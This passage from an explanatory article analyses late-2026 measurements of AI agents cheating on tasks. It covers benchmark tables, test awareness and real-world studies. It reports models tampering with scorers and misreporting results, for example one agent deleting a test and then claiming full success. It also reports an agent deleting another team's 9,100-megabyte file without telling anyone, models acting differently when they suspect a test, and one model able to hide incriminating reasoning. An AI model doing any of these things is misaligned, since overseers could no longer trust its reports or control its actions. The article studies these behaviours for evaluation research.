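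Anyone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would think the penalty was working. Selection alone is enough to produce this result, even if the model doesn't know that anyone is reading, because the penalty lowers the reward for mentioning a shortcut.

### The December 2026 figures

Models commonly cheated on tests until recently. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, described models that exploited bugs in scoring code. The models showed that they knew users did not want this, and they disavowed cheating when asked. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on its tests of five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. According to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026), all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

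In December, several news outlets reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it.

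| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan keeps the test items private so they don't end up in training data. It pays for these public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

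The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be chance, but differences between neighbours could be. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Each figure is also an average over scenarios, which can hide cheating concentrated in a few of them. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, about the same as Fable 5.2.

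### What a low rate can show

A model that knows what graders look for might earn a low rate by recognising tests. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model thinks it is being tested, t its rate of cheating in those runs, and u its rate in the others. Then

measured rate = a × t + (1 − a) × u.

Suppose a model cheats 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 30% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of runs, the measured rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%. A model that cheats 3.9% of the time whether or not it suspects a test would get the same result. More runs of the same test would estimate the rate more precisely but would not show which kind of model produced it.

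To tell them apart, an evaluator has to change what the model believes about the situation while keeping the task the same. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a task that offers a tempting shortcut, by adding a sentence to the start of the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7% with the added sentence. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell from 57% to 53%.

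If the sentence works by making Fable 5.2 suspect a test, the model must cheat in at least 34% of the runs where it doesn't suspect one, since the original 34% averages over both kinds of run. But the sentence could also work by reminding the model to behave well. The experiment covers one unusual task, and peralice, who did the work in a couple of days, calls the findings very tentative.

The same post shows how a low cheating rate can reflect what an evaluator fails to notice. On peralice's own benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average and almost never in most environments. Even the remaining cases first looked like false alarms by the automatic graders, but closer inspection showed that the model had described its solutions using numbers that differed in important ways from those in its code. It also exploited flaws in the scorer on a separate programming task whose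 target was hard to reach honestly. Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time on peralice's benchmark but tied with Fable 5.2 on Gray Swan's, so a model's rate depends heavily on which scenarios the evaluator chose.

The newest models are often aware that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator examined the model's internal activity and a judge scored each transcript. In 43% of transcripts, the judge found that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But according to cheema, Anthropic published little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether awareness made the behaviour better or worse. Without such an estimate, readers can't correct the measured rates of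 behaviour.

The same doubt applies to OpenAI's models. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported that GPT-6 Astra was remarkably aware of evaluations and could, by OpenAI's account, alter its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment results.

### The case that the improvement is real

We would also expect less cheating if developers had repaired their graders. In the drawer experiments, replacing the learned reward with the ground truth was alone enough to prevent the rise in wrong-drawer openings, without anyone having to change the robot's aims. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's better behaviour to changes ranging from the composition of its early training data to the grading during reinforcement learning. If the new graders no longer reward cheating, training is less likely to produce it. Critics doubt that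 OpenAI could have solved the problem in the short time between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, but a corrected reward can change a policy quickly, as it did in the cube experiments.

OpenAI also compared the two models on a simulation built from more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given its coding agent, Codex. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Tasks taken from real work should be harder to recognise as tests than invented scenarios with an obvious temptation. The comparison still relies on a monitor noticing the misbehaviour, and Astra is harder to monitor.

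Test awareness alone does not explain the ranking well either. Fable 5.1 barely changed its behaviour when told in peralice's prompt that it was being tested, so a model can know about a test and still cheat. For awareness to produce a low cheating rate, the model must also have learned that evaluators penalise cheating, and must act on this. That behaviour would be a result of training, and it could also reduce cheating in deployment as long as the model can't be sure that nobody is checking.

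Anthropic has some evidence that a model's good behaviour does not depend much on thinking about a grader. In an experiment described in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which was released before the 5.2 models, researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being graded. If the model had behaved well only to satisfy a grader, this should have made it behave worse. The main effect was that some habits of style and presentation that graders encourage became rarer, and the researchers saw no egregious increase in misaligned behaviour. These representations were also less active in deployment than in the relevant training environments.

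The improvement could be real but limited to the test conditions. More capable models can solve more tasks honestly, so they have less need to cheat, and cheating may return when the tasks get harder. Agents may also behave differently in groups. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record.

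Real use provides a check that doesn't depend on a convincing test. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for their own work. Around 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success. One agent deleted a test it couldn't convert, then announced that it had converted the whole set. Zhang published these results in August 2026, so they can't show whether the models released that autumn do better. Repeating the study with those models would help, although it would count only the misrepresentations that a reviewer could detect from the session record.
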